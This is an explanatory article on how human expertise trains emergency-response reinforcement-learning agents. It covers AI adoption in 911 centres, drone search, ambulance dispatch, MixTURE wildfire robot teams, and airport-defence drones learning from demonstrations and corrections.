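# How experts train autonomous emergency-response agents, and what their feedback costs

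## Why emergency-response agents need human teachers

An autonomous emergency-response agent is a program that observes an emergency and chooses how to respond. It might decide where to send crews or drones during a wildfire, whom to treat first at a mass-casualty scene, or which power line to switch after a grid fault before neighbouring lines overload. Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means they improve through trial and error. Trial and error doesn't teach them everything they need, so researchers add the judgement of firefighters, medics and grid operators, or of volunteers who stand in for them. Collecting that judgement takes hours of people's time.

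### How far emergency services use AI now

The most recent figures come from the centres that answer 911 calls. Carey's *Survey* (2026), published on the trade site EMS1, reported that 42% of centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. The respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers. A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) reported the higher share in its title, citing research by APCO International, the professional association for these centres, and RapidSOS, a technology vendor. Both articles list the same three priority tasks, so they probably describe one survey, and much of the gap may come from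 how loosely "exploring" is read. Both figures include centres that are still considering or testing AI, so neither is the share that already has it at work.

Where emergency centres use AI, it mostly reduces people's workload. CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), a leaflet from the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, describes AI as a decision-support tool that centres are gradually introducing to cope with staff shortages, tight budgets and rising demand. By August 2026, some short-staffed centres had handed non-emergency calls to AI, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026). Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported that month that Westcomm Regional Dispatch planned to do the same in phases, with support for several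 languages.

Seattle's fire department is an exception. It has used AI on live 911 medical calls since 2023, but its record is not encouraging. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that the department had never addressed a 2019 memo warning that the technology could introduce bias based on accent, disability and race. Experts now want the department to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation. APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* describes a working group that is still writing a best-practice standard for emergency communications centres, covering topics including training, cybersecurity and legal questions.

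Agents that would decide which crew goes into which building, a very different task from transcribing a call, exist mainly in simulators. Forestry has a similar gap between simulation and practice. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) note in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have explored forest robots thoroughly in simulation but have deployed few in real forests because of problems with robustness and security.

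### Reinforcement learning with one drone

Suppose a storm has flattened a district and one injured person lies somewhere in it. A map divides the district into a ten-by-ten grid of squares. A drone starts in the south-west corner, and its camera can search the square directly below.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next: the drone's square, the squares it has already searched, its remaining battery charge, and the victim's square. The drone doesn't know where the victim is. It works from an *observation*, which is whatever its sensors and memory supply about the state. An *action* is a choice available to the drone, in this case moving one square north, south, east or west. A designer could also define actions more coarsely, such as "search the school" or "return to base". In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*,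 Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) similarly describe a household robot whose actions may be motor commands to single joints or whole errands such as fetching an object.

After each action the drone receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. In this example, the reward is 100 for the move that finds the victim and 0 for every other move. The drone's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. "Fly to the nearest unsearched square" is a policy, and so is "pick a direction at random".

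One reward describes one move, while a search is a long string of moves. The quantity that the drone learns to maximise is therefore the *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards from the present moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a search that finds the victim on the fourth move has a return of 100 × 0.9³, or 72.9, while one that finds the victim on the tenth move has a return of 38.7. The discount therefore favors faster searches, even without an explicit instruction to hurry.

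Training starts from a policy that moves more or less at random. Over many simulated flights, the program records the returns that followed each action in each situation. If flights that began by heading east have averaged 41, and flights that began by heading north 36, the policy chooses east more often. It still tries north now and then, since the early averages may have been luck. The program makes the same adjustment for every situation the drone meets, over thousands of flights, until the policy stops improving.

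Ambulance dispatch is a real emergency task that fits this framework well. In *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hua and Zaman defined the state as the location of the current call and a list of which ambulances are free, and the action as the choice of a free ambulance to send. The goal was to minimise response time rather than maximise a reward. Cities usually send the closest free ambulance, a rule Hua and Zaman call myopic because it ignores the next call. Suppose the closest ambulance is 4 minutes away and another is 6 minutes away, but the closest is also the only one near a busy district. If the closest one goes and a second call comes from that district, the other ambulance takes 14 minutes to get there, for a total response time of 18 minutes. If the farther one goes first, it takes 6 minutes, and the closer one can then reach the second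 call in 3, for a total of 9.

Their method for small systems starts from a random policy and works out the long-run cost of every state under it. It then changes the choice in each state to the ambulance with the lowest sum of two things, the response time now and the expected cost of the situation that the dispatch leaves behind. The two steps repeat until no choice changes. The difficulty is size. With 100 districts and 20 ambulances there are 100 × 2²⁰ states, about 105 million, so for larger systems Hua and Zaman had the program learn the costs from simulated calls. The learned policy beat the closest-unit rule in their numerical experiments. (They minimised the plain average response time and left out discounting, on the ground that a discounted response time is hard to interpret.)

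### What the reward leaves out

No medic or dispatcher had to teach that program during training. It had a steady stream of calls to learn from, a penalty signal with every dispatch, and an objective simple enough to state in two words, but an agent training for disasters has none of these.

An agent that learns by trial and error needs thousands of trials, but a given city may see an earthquake that brings down a whole district only once in several generations. Even with enough earthquakes, nobody would let a half-trained drone overlook real people while it learned. The agent therefore has to practice in a simulator written by people, and it can't learn about anything they leave out, such as smoke on the lens or a survivor waving a shirt.

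The reward also comes late. A drone that finds the victim on its thirtieth move receives 29 zero rewards first. The discounted return from its first move is 100 × 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7, whether its opening moves were useful or wasted. A flight that finds nobody yields zero throughout, and many flights early in training end that way. Metz and colleagues list the need for large amounts of data and the difficulty of assigning credit to single actions as common problems in reinforcement learning with sparse rewards. They add that human experts can help by guiding the agent's exploration or by helping it when it gets stuck.

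A faster computer eases those problems but does not help decide what the reward should be. Suppose an agent must choose between two plans for searching a damaged building. The quick plan takes 20 minutes and has a 15% chance of missing the victim. The thorough plan takes 40 minutes and lowers that chance to 5%, but a crew has to spend 10 minutes under an unstable wall. If the reward function deducts 1 point for each minute of searching and 300 for a missed victim, the quick plan loses 20 + 45 = 65 points on average. The thorough plan loses 40 + 15 = 55, plus a penalty for the crew's time under the wall. If that penalty is 0.5 points per minute, the total is 60 and the agent learns to be thorough. At 2 points per minute, the total is 75 and the agent learns to be quick. The plans tie at 1 point per minute. Surveying the building cannot determine whether 0.5 or 2 is right, and even an experienced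 incident commander, who makes this trade-off in practice, would probably struggle to name a figure.

Metz and colleagues write that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem itself. They add that in some cases a true reward may not exist, because people's judgements are subjective and may contradict one another.

The earlier research that Hua and Zaman review does not agree on an objective for ambulance dispatch, even though response time can serve as one. Some teams minimised the mean response time, and others the share of calls answered too late. Other models maximised patients' chances of survival or the coverage of high-risk patients, and one added constraints for fairness. These objectives are all defensible but can yield different policies, and somebody chose between them before any computation began. Retzlaff and colleagues argue that reinforcement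 learning always has people in the loop, even when the finished agent works alone, because people define the problem and the reward. If they are right, the remaining question is whether the judgement comes from a programmer's guess or from someone who knows the work.

### What people can give the agent

The simplest form of human input is a *demonstration*. An experienced pilot flies the search, the computer records what the pilot saw and did at each step, and training adjusts the policy to act as the pilot did. This requires a skilled pilot for the full length of every flight. The record doesn't show why the pilot turned left, and it contains little about situations that a good pilot never gets into, such as how to get out of smoke when the pilot always keeps clear of it.

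With a *correction*, the drone flies itself while the expert watches. If it heads for a smoke column, the expert takes over, steers around the smoke and hands back control, and the takeover becomes training data. The great advantage of these data is that they come from situations where the policy goes wrong. However, the expert has to watch constantly, and periods without intervention are ambiguous because the expert may have approved of the flying, tolerated it, or looked away.

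People who cannot fly a drone may still be able to tell a good search from a bad one, and *preference feedback* uses that judgment to train the agent. The expert watches two recorded flights and picks the better one, or asks for more of something, such as a slower pass over the collapsed school. Each answer takes little time. But a choice between two flights does not include why one is better or by how much, and if both were poor, the expert cannot demonstrate a good one.

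A *rating* is a score, or a simple good or bad signal, for what the drone has just done. Each rating takes about as little effort as any feedback a person can give, although someone has to be watching. It can be hard to tell which action a rating refers to. If the expert presses "bad" two seconds late, the rating may count against a harmless move that came after the mistake. A low score also doesn't show what the drone should have done instead.

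To get *measured priorities*, researchers give an incident commander a series of written or simulated cases before the agent acts. Each case sets one good against another, such as a faster search against a safer crew. From the answers, the researchers estimate how much weight the commander gives to each good, and they set the agent to match. The commander doesn't have to fly or watch any flights, but the method doesn't teach the agent how to fly a search, and it misses any concern that the cases did not cover.

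Different kinds of feedback can be compared by treating each piece as a choice from a set of options, an approach Metz and colleagues take from earlier work by Jeon and colleagues. Someone comparing two flights picks one of two, which carries at most one bit of information. A score on a five-point scale carries at most 2.3 bits. A demonstration of 30 moves, with four directions open at each, picks one of 4³⁰ paths and carries up to 60 bits. A demonstration can therefore be an efficient way to teach, but much of what it contains is habit, such as whether the pilot sweeps the rows from the left or the right. A single well-chosen comparison can address the specific point in doubt.

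Researchers can also use preferences and ratings to train a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how people would judge a behaviour and supplies the reward in their place. The drone can then practise for as many simulated flights as the computers can run, without taking up more of the experts' time. If the reward model has learned the experts' mistakes, the drone will learn them too, and collecting more answers removes only the mistakes that the experts don't share.

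### Teaching an agent and approving its actions

All five forms of input change how the agent behaves from then on. Much of the public discussion about keeping a human in charge is instead about a person who approves single actions while the system is running. For example, if a drone proposes to enter a smoke-filled stairwell and the operator presses "no", the drone stays outside. But its policy hasn't changed, so it will propose the same action at the next stairwell.

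Retzlaff and colleagues separate correction from approval in time by dividing an agent's life into development, learning, evaluation and deployment. In the learning phase, a human expert guides the agent and may forbid certain actions. In the evaluation phase, experts in the field decide whether the agent is ready, needs more training, or has been solving the wrong problem. After deployment, the developers must still decide whether the policy stays fixed or keeps learning. If they record each rejection and retrain the agent on those records, the approval process also becomes a way to correct the agent.

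Teaching an agent and approving its actions also take different amounts of human time. Suppose an expert judges 200 pairs of flights at 15 seconds a pair. That takes 50 minutes, once. An operator who approves 40 proposals per search at the same speed spends 10 minutes on every search, and by the sixth search has spent more time than the expert. Unlike training, approval gives the operator a chance to stop a bad action in a situation that nobody foresaw. But it also takes up the operator's attention during an emergency, when they have the least to spare, whereas teaching can be done at a quieter time.

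Nearly 60% of respondents to a survey by PowerDMS, a software vendor, reported staffing shortages, according to its press release *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI*. The survey covered 1,975 people in policing, corrections, emergency communications, fire and ambulance services. The short-staffed services that might gain most from a well-taught agent may also have few people free to teach it.

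## Wildfire teams: one person demonstrates for many robots

The drone in the flattened district worked alone, and the victim did not move. A wildfire spreads while a team of robots looks for it, and the robot that finds it may be unable to put it out. Someone teaching such a team by demonstration has to show every robot what to do.

### The FireCommander simulator

In *FireCommander*, Seraj, Wu and Gombolay (2020) describe a game they built at the Georgia Institute of Technology to study such teams. The map shows houses, hospitals, power stations, roads and lakes, but the fires are hidden at first. Sensing robots can find fires but can't fight them, while extinguishing robots can drop water but have no sensors and depend on others to direct them.

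A sensing robot detects every fire in view at its lowest safe altitude, but only 40% of them at its highest, where it covers a wider area. Water sometimes fails to put a fire out, batteries and tanks run down, and new fires can break out at any time. Wind and vegetation determine how fast the fires spread, according to a simplified version of FARSITE, a model that the US Forest Service and National Park Service use.

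The player loses 0.1 points per time step for every burning spot. The penalty rises to 5 points per step for a fire on a power station or the robots' own depot, 2 for a hospital and 1 for a house. An incident commander with patients in the hospital might well rank it above the power station. Researchers can change the numbers, but they still have to choose some, which is the same difficulty as setting a penalty for a crew's time under an unstable wall.

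Demonstrations offer a way around this problem, and Seraj and colleagues designed the game to record them. A player who protects the hospital first shows that priority without putting a number on it. The game saves the player's clicks and key presses along with the state of the fire and the robots, in enough detail to replay the whole session. Researchers can use the 24 preset scenarios to compare how different people fight the same fires. But players see a running score, so the designers' weights probably influence the demonstrations too.

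### Why a team is hard to demonstrate for

Suppose a sensing drone finds a fire in the north of the map, and the player sends a ground robot north to put it out. In the next game the fire is in the east, and the player sends the robot east. Both moves make sense to the player, who sees the whole screen. But the ground robot has no sensors, so its record shows the same empty observation followed by "north" in one game and "east" in the other, and a policy trained on that record can only guess which way to go.

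In *Mixed-Initiative Multiagent Apprenticeship Learning for Human Training of Robot Teams*, Seraj, Xiong and colleagues (2023) have each robot act on its own observations and on messages from robots nearby. With a message from the drone, the ground robot can tell the two games apart. A central computer that received every robot's observations could copy the player directly, but they reject that design because it scales badly and one failure can stop the whole team.

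Under earlier methods, the demonstrator also had to choose the robots' messages. For each robot in turn, the person looked at what it could see, chose a message for it to broadcast, and then chose its move. In a 30-step game with ten robots, this adds 300 message choices to the 300 moves. The person also had to keep track of what information each robot had, which was much less than the person had.

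Seraj and colleagues point out that getting several experts together to each play one robot is expensive, and that the experts would coordinate by talking, which is hard to translate into robot messages.

### How the robots learn to act and to communicate

In MixTURE, a method by Seraj and colleagues, one person instead demonstrates only the moves, and the robots develop their own messages during training. The messages are lists of numbers that have no meaning at first. Training adjusts them according to how they affect the receiving robots' moves.

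The robots learn the moves mainly through *adversarial imitation*, which trains two kinds of network against each other. One is the robot's policy. The other is a *discriminator*, a classifier that receives an observation $o$ and an action $a$ and estimates the probability $D(o,a)$ that they came from the human demonstrations. Training the discriminator means minimising

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\log D(o,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}[\log(1 - D(o,a))]$$

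The loss is small when $D$ is close to 1 on the person's moves and close to 0 on the robot's. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The robots play the game with their current policies and exchange messages.
2. Each robot receives a reward of $\log D(o,a)$ for each move. A move that the discriminator rates 90% likely to be human earns −0.11, and one that it rates 20% likely earns −1.61.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the policies to collect more of this reward.
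4. The discriminator trains again on the new moves, so that yesterday's passable imitation may no longer earn a good reward.

If training succeeds, the robots' moves become so similar to the person's that the discriminator can't tell them apart and outputs 50%. Nobody has to write a reward function for fighting fires. However, every reward is negative, so each extra step lowers the total, which encourages the robots to finish quickly whatever the demonstrations contain. That incentive suits a game about speed but might not suit a patrol.

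A discriminator that uses only one robot's observations would be of little use for a ground robot without sensors, since every move looks equally reasonable when the observation is empty. Seraj and colleagues therefore give each discriminator the whole team's observations to classify a single robot's action. They also add a copying term, which directly rewards a policy for choosing the demonstrated move. When they used copying only before practice, practice added little, and on one FireCommander map it made the robots worse. Keeping the copying term throughout training gave the best results.

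The messages need some discipline as well. A drone might send one signal for a fire in the north today and a quite different one for the same fire tomorrow. MixTURE discourages this by increasing the *mutual information* between a robot's message $z$ and the team's observations $o$:

$$I(z;o) = H(z) - H(z \mid o)$$

Here $H(z)$ is the entropy of the message, or a listener's uncertainty about it in advance, and $H(z \mid o)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the listener knows the observations. Suppose a drone uses four messages equally often, so $H(z)$ is 2 bits. If each quarter of the map has its own message, the observations determine the message and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the drone picks messages at random, the mutual information is zero.

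Computing this quantity exactly is intractable, so Seraj and colleagues use a substitute. An extra network reconstructs each outgoing message from the whole team's actions and the messages the sender received, and training penalises the squared error. Predictable messages give a small error, even if a robot always sends the same one, so the incentive to send something useful has to come from the imitation reward. The finished robots run without the extra network. The penalty made learning much faster on a small FireCommander map, but Seraj and colleagues found it hard to tune for consistent gains.

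### Tests with an artificial teacher

Before using human data, Seraj and colleagues trained the robots on demonstrations by a program. The program kept a map of where fire was likely, sent the sensing robots to the most uncertain places and sent the extinguishing robots to the nearest known fire. The table gives the average number of steps each team needed to put out every fire in FireCommander. The limit was 80 steps, so a result of 80 means the team ran out of time.

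| Method | 3 robots, 5×5 map | 6 robots, 10×10 map | 10 robots, 20×20 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teaching program itself | 14.4 | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| MixTURE | 22.3 | 34.8 | 56.5 |
| Copying alone, with learned messages | 39.0 | 44.7 | 72.9 |
| Adversarial imitation with demonstrated messages | 77.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on the game's reward | 78.8 | 79.1 | 80.0 |

MixTURE beat every other learning method tested, and learned messages made a large difference. The robots still performed much worse than their teacher, taking about one and a half times as many steps on the smallest map and more than twice as many on the other two.

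### The study with 55 volunteers

Seraj and colleagues recruited 55 demonstrators, with an average age of 25, through advertisements on a university campus. They do not mention any fire professionals among them. Each person practised and then played six rounds in a session of 60 to 75 minutes. They played two rounds at each of three difficulty levels, one demonstrating only the moves and the other demonstrating the messages too.

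Participants moved the robots one at a time with the arrow keys. In the rounds with messages, a menu of eight options appeared before every move. Six of the options also required choosing a map quadrant, which made 26 possible messages. The hardest level had ten robots and ten initial fires on a 20-by-20 map.

Leaving out the messages lowered the participants' workload by 44.3% on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about the effort a task demands. Their ratings on a usability questionnaire rose by 46.1%. They also took less time per step and scored higher in the game. Participants put out more fires in the easy and medium rounds with messages, but only because the fires had had longer to multiply.

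The game's rules explain part of the difference in scores, because the fire kept spreading and the score kept falling while participants read the menu. The drop in workload is more informative, but it comes from skipping the messages, so any training method without them would also reduce workload.

Seraj and colleagues then trained robots on the recordings and tested them on maps with one initial fire. MixTURE learned to put the fires out, while the earlier method, trained on the rounds with demonstrated messages, did not. They report that MixTURE performed roughly 42 to 77% better. They suspect two causes for the gap: people choose poor messages because they don't fully know what each robot can see, and the extra work of choosing messages makes their moves worse. The comparison can't separate these causes, because the two methods learned from different recordings.

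Experience with video games, or with FireCommander itself, did not correlate significantly with performance or workload. That is encouraging for anyone who needs to find demonstrators quickly, but it doesn't show whether firefighting experience matters. MixTURE also doesn't correct for bad demonstrations, because it learns to imitate the volunteers as if they were experts.

### Small errors that grow

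A robot that copies a demonstrator may make a small mistake and end up somewhere the demonstrator never went. A drone, for example, might drift into smoke that its pilot always avoided. The robot's next move is then closer to a guess, and a bad guess takes it further from the demonstrated path. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

Suppose a robot makes a wrong move 1% of the time in familiar situations. If its mistakes had no consequences, it would make half a wrong move, on average, in a mission of 50 moves. Now suppose that after its first mistake it is lost, and every move from then on is wrong. The chance that it has made no mistake by move $t$ is $0.99^t$, so the expected number of wrong moves is

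$$\sum_{t=1}^{50} (1 - 0.99^t) \approx 10.9$$

That is about 22 times as many. Over 100 moves the number of errors is 37.2, so doubling the mission's length more than triples them. Real robots sometimes recover, so the true number lies between the two cases. A team has more chances to make an error. With ten such robots, the chance that none makes an error in 50 moves is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1%.

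A spreading fire makes this worse because it changes even when the robots do nothing. A robot that arrives ten steps late faces a larger fire than the one in the demonstration. The location it received may also be out of date, and an extinguishing robot cannot check it.

An earlier paper from the same laboratory gives a formula for a closely related problem. Seraj, Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Safe Coordination of Human-Robot Firefighting Teams*, wanted drones to keep watch on fires near crews on the ground. They calculated an upper limit on the time a drone needs to revisit $n$ moving points of fire:

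$$T = \frac{L}{v/2 - 2\zeta(n-1)}$$

$L$ is the length of the shortest network of lines that joins the points, $v$ is the drone's speed, and $\zeta$ (zeta) is the speed of the fastest fire. For six points, a network of 1,000 metres and a drone that flies at 10 metres per second, the limit is 200 seconds if the fires stand still. If they move at 0.25 metres per second, the limit doubles to 400 seconds, because a longer tour gives the fires more time to move apart, which makes the tour longer again. At 0.5 metres per second, the denominator reaches zero and the formula no longer guarantees that the drone will complete its tour. A robot that falls behind its demonstrator also gives the fires more time to move apart, which lengthens its tour and delays it further.

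Adversarial imitation should help somewhat, since the robots practise in situations their own actions create and lose reward when their behaviour stops resembling the person's. In the tests with the artificial teacher, MixTURE needed far fewer steps than copying alone. Compounding error would produce such a gap, but Seraj and colleagues didn't test for it, and practice may help in other ways. Practice also requires a simulator in which the robots can fail safely. Alternatively, an expert can correct the robot after it has strayed.

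### Later wildfire agents and their teachers

Much of the work since then has relied more on better simulators and less on human teachers. In *JaxWildfire*, Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues (2025) built a simulator that runs 6 to 35 times faster than existing ones and used it to train fire-suppression policies by reinforcement learning. *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that directs a firefighting fleet in a simulation of the January 2025 Palisades fire and receives a reward based on the damage. The helicopter agent in *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* (2026) also learned in simulation, using real terrain and weather data.

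Without demonstrations, it is hard to tell which robots in a team did something useful. A shared reward gives the same number to the crew that stopped the fire and the crew that stood idle, whereas a demonstration contains a separate example for each. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) addresses this by computing each agent's contribution. For each of eight simulated agents (crews, bulldozers and aircraft), the simulator reran the latest step without that agent's firefighting and measured how much more would have burned. Training on this difference lowered the burn score, a measure of how long the map's squares burned, from 26.6% to 20.9%. A network that estimated each agent's contribution did no better than the shared reward, and the credit it assigned was 9 to 42 times too large. So feedback for individual robots helps only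 if it is accurate, and computing it exactly requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

Other researchers have moved to agents that run on language models. Hyun, Waytowich and Chen (2025) built *CREW-Wildfire* instead of extending FireCommander because FireCommander lacked support for very large teams and flexible communication. Their simulator can hold more than 2,000 agents, too many for anyone to demonstrate a move for each.

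Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026), in *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, used an extended version of it to test a much less laborious form of human input. A person designed the team's chain of command before the mission, and language models did the rest. For the largest team, of 50 agents, the person put one manager in charge of ordering the phases and five managers below it in charge of dividing up the work within each phase. Teams with a human-designed hierarchy succeeded in 53.1% of runs, compared with 42.2% when one language model designed the hierarchy and a second criticised it, and 6.9% to 13.5% for four earlier methods. The gap between human and model designs arose largely because agents were given the wrong tasks, which caused 8.4% of runs to fail with the human design and 21.0% with the model's. Newer models may narrow the gap, although larger models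 did not reliably do better in these tests. Ji and colleagues call the designer a human expert, but this does not necessarily mean a firefighter.

A person can also supervise a team of robots without steering every one. In *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance* (2024), the operator switches between robots in a hide-and-seek task and takes control only when necessary, while the others follow their existing policies. Nobody seems to have tried this with a team of wildfire robots.

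Wildfire software also uses firefighters' knowledge in other ways. In *Hierarchical Framework for Optimizing Wildfire Surveillance and Suppression using Human-Autonomous Teaming*, Al-Husseini, Wray and Kochenderfer (2024) wrote standard practice into a planner by hand, including five types of water drop and the direction a helicopter flies for each. The planner steers two drones but only advises the helicopter's pilot. In simulation it outperformed the comparison methods, which included existing firefighting techniques, by up to 242% on moderate fires and 60% on fast ones. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (2026) uses past decisions about where to send crews, which depended mainly on each fire's area, to inform a baseline for comparison with its optimiser. The optimiser doesn't learn to imitate those decisions.

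No published wildfire agent appears to have learned from demonstrations by fire professionals. Recruiting some for the MixTURE experiment would have been less informative than one might expect, because in that version of the game fire doesn't harm the robots, and an extinguishing robot has to stand on top of a fire to put it out. An experienced firefighter who kept an escape route open would only have finished later and scored lower.

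## Airport protection: demonstrations compared with corrections

The wildfire volunteers had to steer every robot on every move. A person can instead let the robots steer themselves and correct them only when something goes wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches by asking each volunteer to try both. In its simulator, five drones guard an airport against an intruding drone. This is a security task, but like a rescue, it gives a team little time and incomplete information.

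### The learning problem

The University of Alberta built the simulator with Thales, AI Redefined (a Montreal company) and other partners, following advice from air-defence specialists. The five defenders start near the airport's restricted zone, and the intruder starts about a kilometre away. The defenders win if one gets within 10 metres of the intruder and disables it before it enters the zone.

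No drone can fly faster than 10 metres per second. A defender that falls behind an intruder flying at full speed will never catch it, so the defenders have to anticipate where it is going. The radar has a 5% chance of missing the intruder each second, and its position readings contain errors. In the simpler of two scenarios, the intruder passes through three fixed points. In the harder one, it passes through a single random point, so the defenders can't memorize its route.

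Each defender observes its east-west and north-south distances to the intruder and to the centre of the zone. It keeps the last three readings of these four numbers, 12 numbers in all, which also show how the intruder is moving. It can't see the other defenders. At every step it chooses between two actions, turning one way or the other.

The team receives a reward of +1 for stopping the intruder and −1 for letting it into the zone. To avoid the long wait for a reward that makes search so hard to learn, each drone also earns a small reward for getting closer to the intruder, in proportion to

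$$d_{t-1} - d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the distance at step $t$. A drone that closes from 300 metres to 295 gains as much as it would lose by drifting back to 300, so it can't collect rewards by flying to and fro.

Unlike MixTURE's robots, the airport drones already have a usable measure of success, and the people are there to help them reach it sooner.

### How people demonstrated and corrected

The volunteers saw the whole map from above. To steer a drone, they clicked on it and placed a waypoint for it to fly to. In the demonstration round, they controlled all five drones this way. In the correction round, a trained agent flew each drone until the volunteer placed a waypoint for it, and took over again when the drone had no waypoints left. Volunteers could pause the game or run it at two or five times normal speed.

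Thirty people agreed to take part and 11 finished. Islam and colleagues recruited them through mailing lists for computing students and at partner companies. Their average age was 26. About 90% were familiar with AI and games, while 80% had no background in drone control or defence. The defence specialists advised on the simulator but did not teach the agent.

Each volunteer was to demonstrate for 30 to 40 episodes, each a single attack from start to finish, and then correct for another 30 to 40. Each round took 30 to 40 minutes. When demonstrating, the volunteers won 62% of episodes in the simple scenario and 64% in the harder one.

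Islam and colleagues kept only winning episodes, 500 from demonstrations and 500 from corrections. At a 64% success rate, 500 wins take about 780 attempts, or 71 per person, so some volunteers must have played much more than expected from the plan. Discarding the losses removes many bad examples but also biases the data towards attacks that were easy to stop.

### Deep Q-learning from demonstrations

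The drones learn by *deep Q-learning*. A neural network estimates a *Q-value*, $Q(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The Q-value is the discounted return the drone can expect if it takes that action now and chooses the best actions afterwards. The drone picks the action with the highest Q-value, except for some random moves during training.

To improve an estimate, the program compares it with a better-informed one from a step later:

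$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward the drone has just received and $s'$ is its new situation. Suppose the network gives a left turn a value of 0.5. The drone turns left, earns 0.01 for getting closer, and reaches a situation where the better action is worth 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.604, and training moves the estimate from 0.5 towards it. Over many updates, a win raises the estimates for the moves that led to it. A second version of the target adds up the rewards from several steps before using an estimate, so a win affects the estimates for earlier moves sooner.

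*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) describes how to add human recordings to this process. This is difficult because a recording contains only the actions the person chose. If the person always turned left at a certain point, the network has no evidence about turning right there, and its initial guess for that turn might be 0.9 by accident. Because the target takes the highest available value, that 0.9 is used to estimate the value of earlier moves. The drone then learns to head for that point to make a right turn that nobody has tried.

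To prevent this, Hester and colleagues add a *margin loss*, which training also tries to minimise:

$$J_E(Q) = \max_a \big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

The margin $l$ is 0 for the demonstrated action $a_E$ and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the demonstrated left turn has a value of 0.5 and the right turn 0.2. Adding the margins gives 0.5 for left and 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 for right. The loss is the larger sum minus the left turn's value, or 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The network already gives the left turn the higher value, but the loss doesn't reach zero until that value exceeds the right turn's by 0.8, for example with values of 0.75 and −0.05. If the right turn accidentally had a value of 0.9, the loss would be 1.2, and training would lower that value.

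Islam and colleagues kept the margin of 0.8, which Hester and colleagues had used for Atari video games. It is a large margin for the airport task. Apart from the small rewards for getting closer, returns there lie between −1 and +1, so a lead of 0.8 implies that a single wrong turn costs 40% of the difference between certain defeat and certain victory. In reality a drone can often undo a wrong turn at the next step. The margin loss is best understood as pressure to copy the person, while the rest of the training pulls the values back towards what actually happens. The full loss combines them:

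$$J = J_{1} + \lambda_1 J_n + \lambda_2 J_E$$

$J_1$ and $J_n$ measure the errors against the one-step and several-step targets, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. (The original method has a fourth term that discourages the network from memorising a small set of recordings, but Islam and colleagues set its weight to zero.)

The program draws its training examples from two memories. One holds up to 100,000 steps of the drones' own recent experience, and the other holds the recorded episodes. Each update uses 64 steps, 30% from the recordings and 70% from the drones' own flights. The drones lose most of their games early on, so the recordings ensure that training still includes wins.

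The exact proportions don't seem to matter much. Islam and colleagues also tried shares of 50% and 70% in the simple scenario, using recordings made by a trained agent, and found no significant difference. Hester and colleagues had let the program set the share by drawing more often on steps whose values it predicted badly. They also trained the network on recordings alone before its first game, which the airport experiment did not do.

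The Atari results show why it helps to combine copying with reward. One person played each of 42 games three to twelve times. In the first million steps of practice, an agent that learned from recordings of this play as well as from reward did better than a reward-only agent on 41 games. The reward-only agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. An agent that only copied scored worse than the human player in every game, while the combined method beat the player's best attempt in 14. Being able to do better than the teacher is particularly useful at the airport, where the teachers lost more than a third of their games.

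### Results at the airport

In the simple scenario, drones trained without recordings reached a success rate of about 90% in 3,500 episodes. With 2,500 recordings from a trained agent, they passed 90% in 1,600 episodes. Learning improved further with 5,000 recordings, and again with 10,000.

Islam and colleagues compared demonstrations with corrections in the harder scenario. Drones that trained on the 500 corrected episodes passed 80% within 1,000 episodes of practice. For drones without help to reach 80%, the paper reports 3,500 episodes in one place and 5,000 or more in another. Corrections therefore sped up learning by a factor of either 3.5 or at least 5.

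Islam's (2024) master's thesis on the same experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment With Reinforcement Learning*, gives the final results over five training runs per method. The table shows the averages for the harder scenario, with standard deviations in brackets. The area under the learning curve summarises performance over all of training, so methods that learn quickly also score better on it.

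| Recordings used in training | Final success rate | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| 500 episodes with human corrections | 95.3% (3.5) | 0.85 (0.02) |
| 500 episodes by a trained agent | 86.2% (9.0) | 0.75 (0.02) |
| 500 human demonstrations | 83.8% (2.2) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| None | 74.2% (9.8) | 0.69 (0.03) |

Corrections outperformed human demonstrations on both measures. Each method had five runs, and every run that used corrections did better than every run that used demonstrations.

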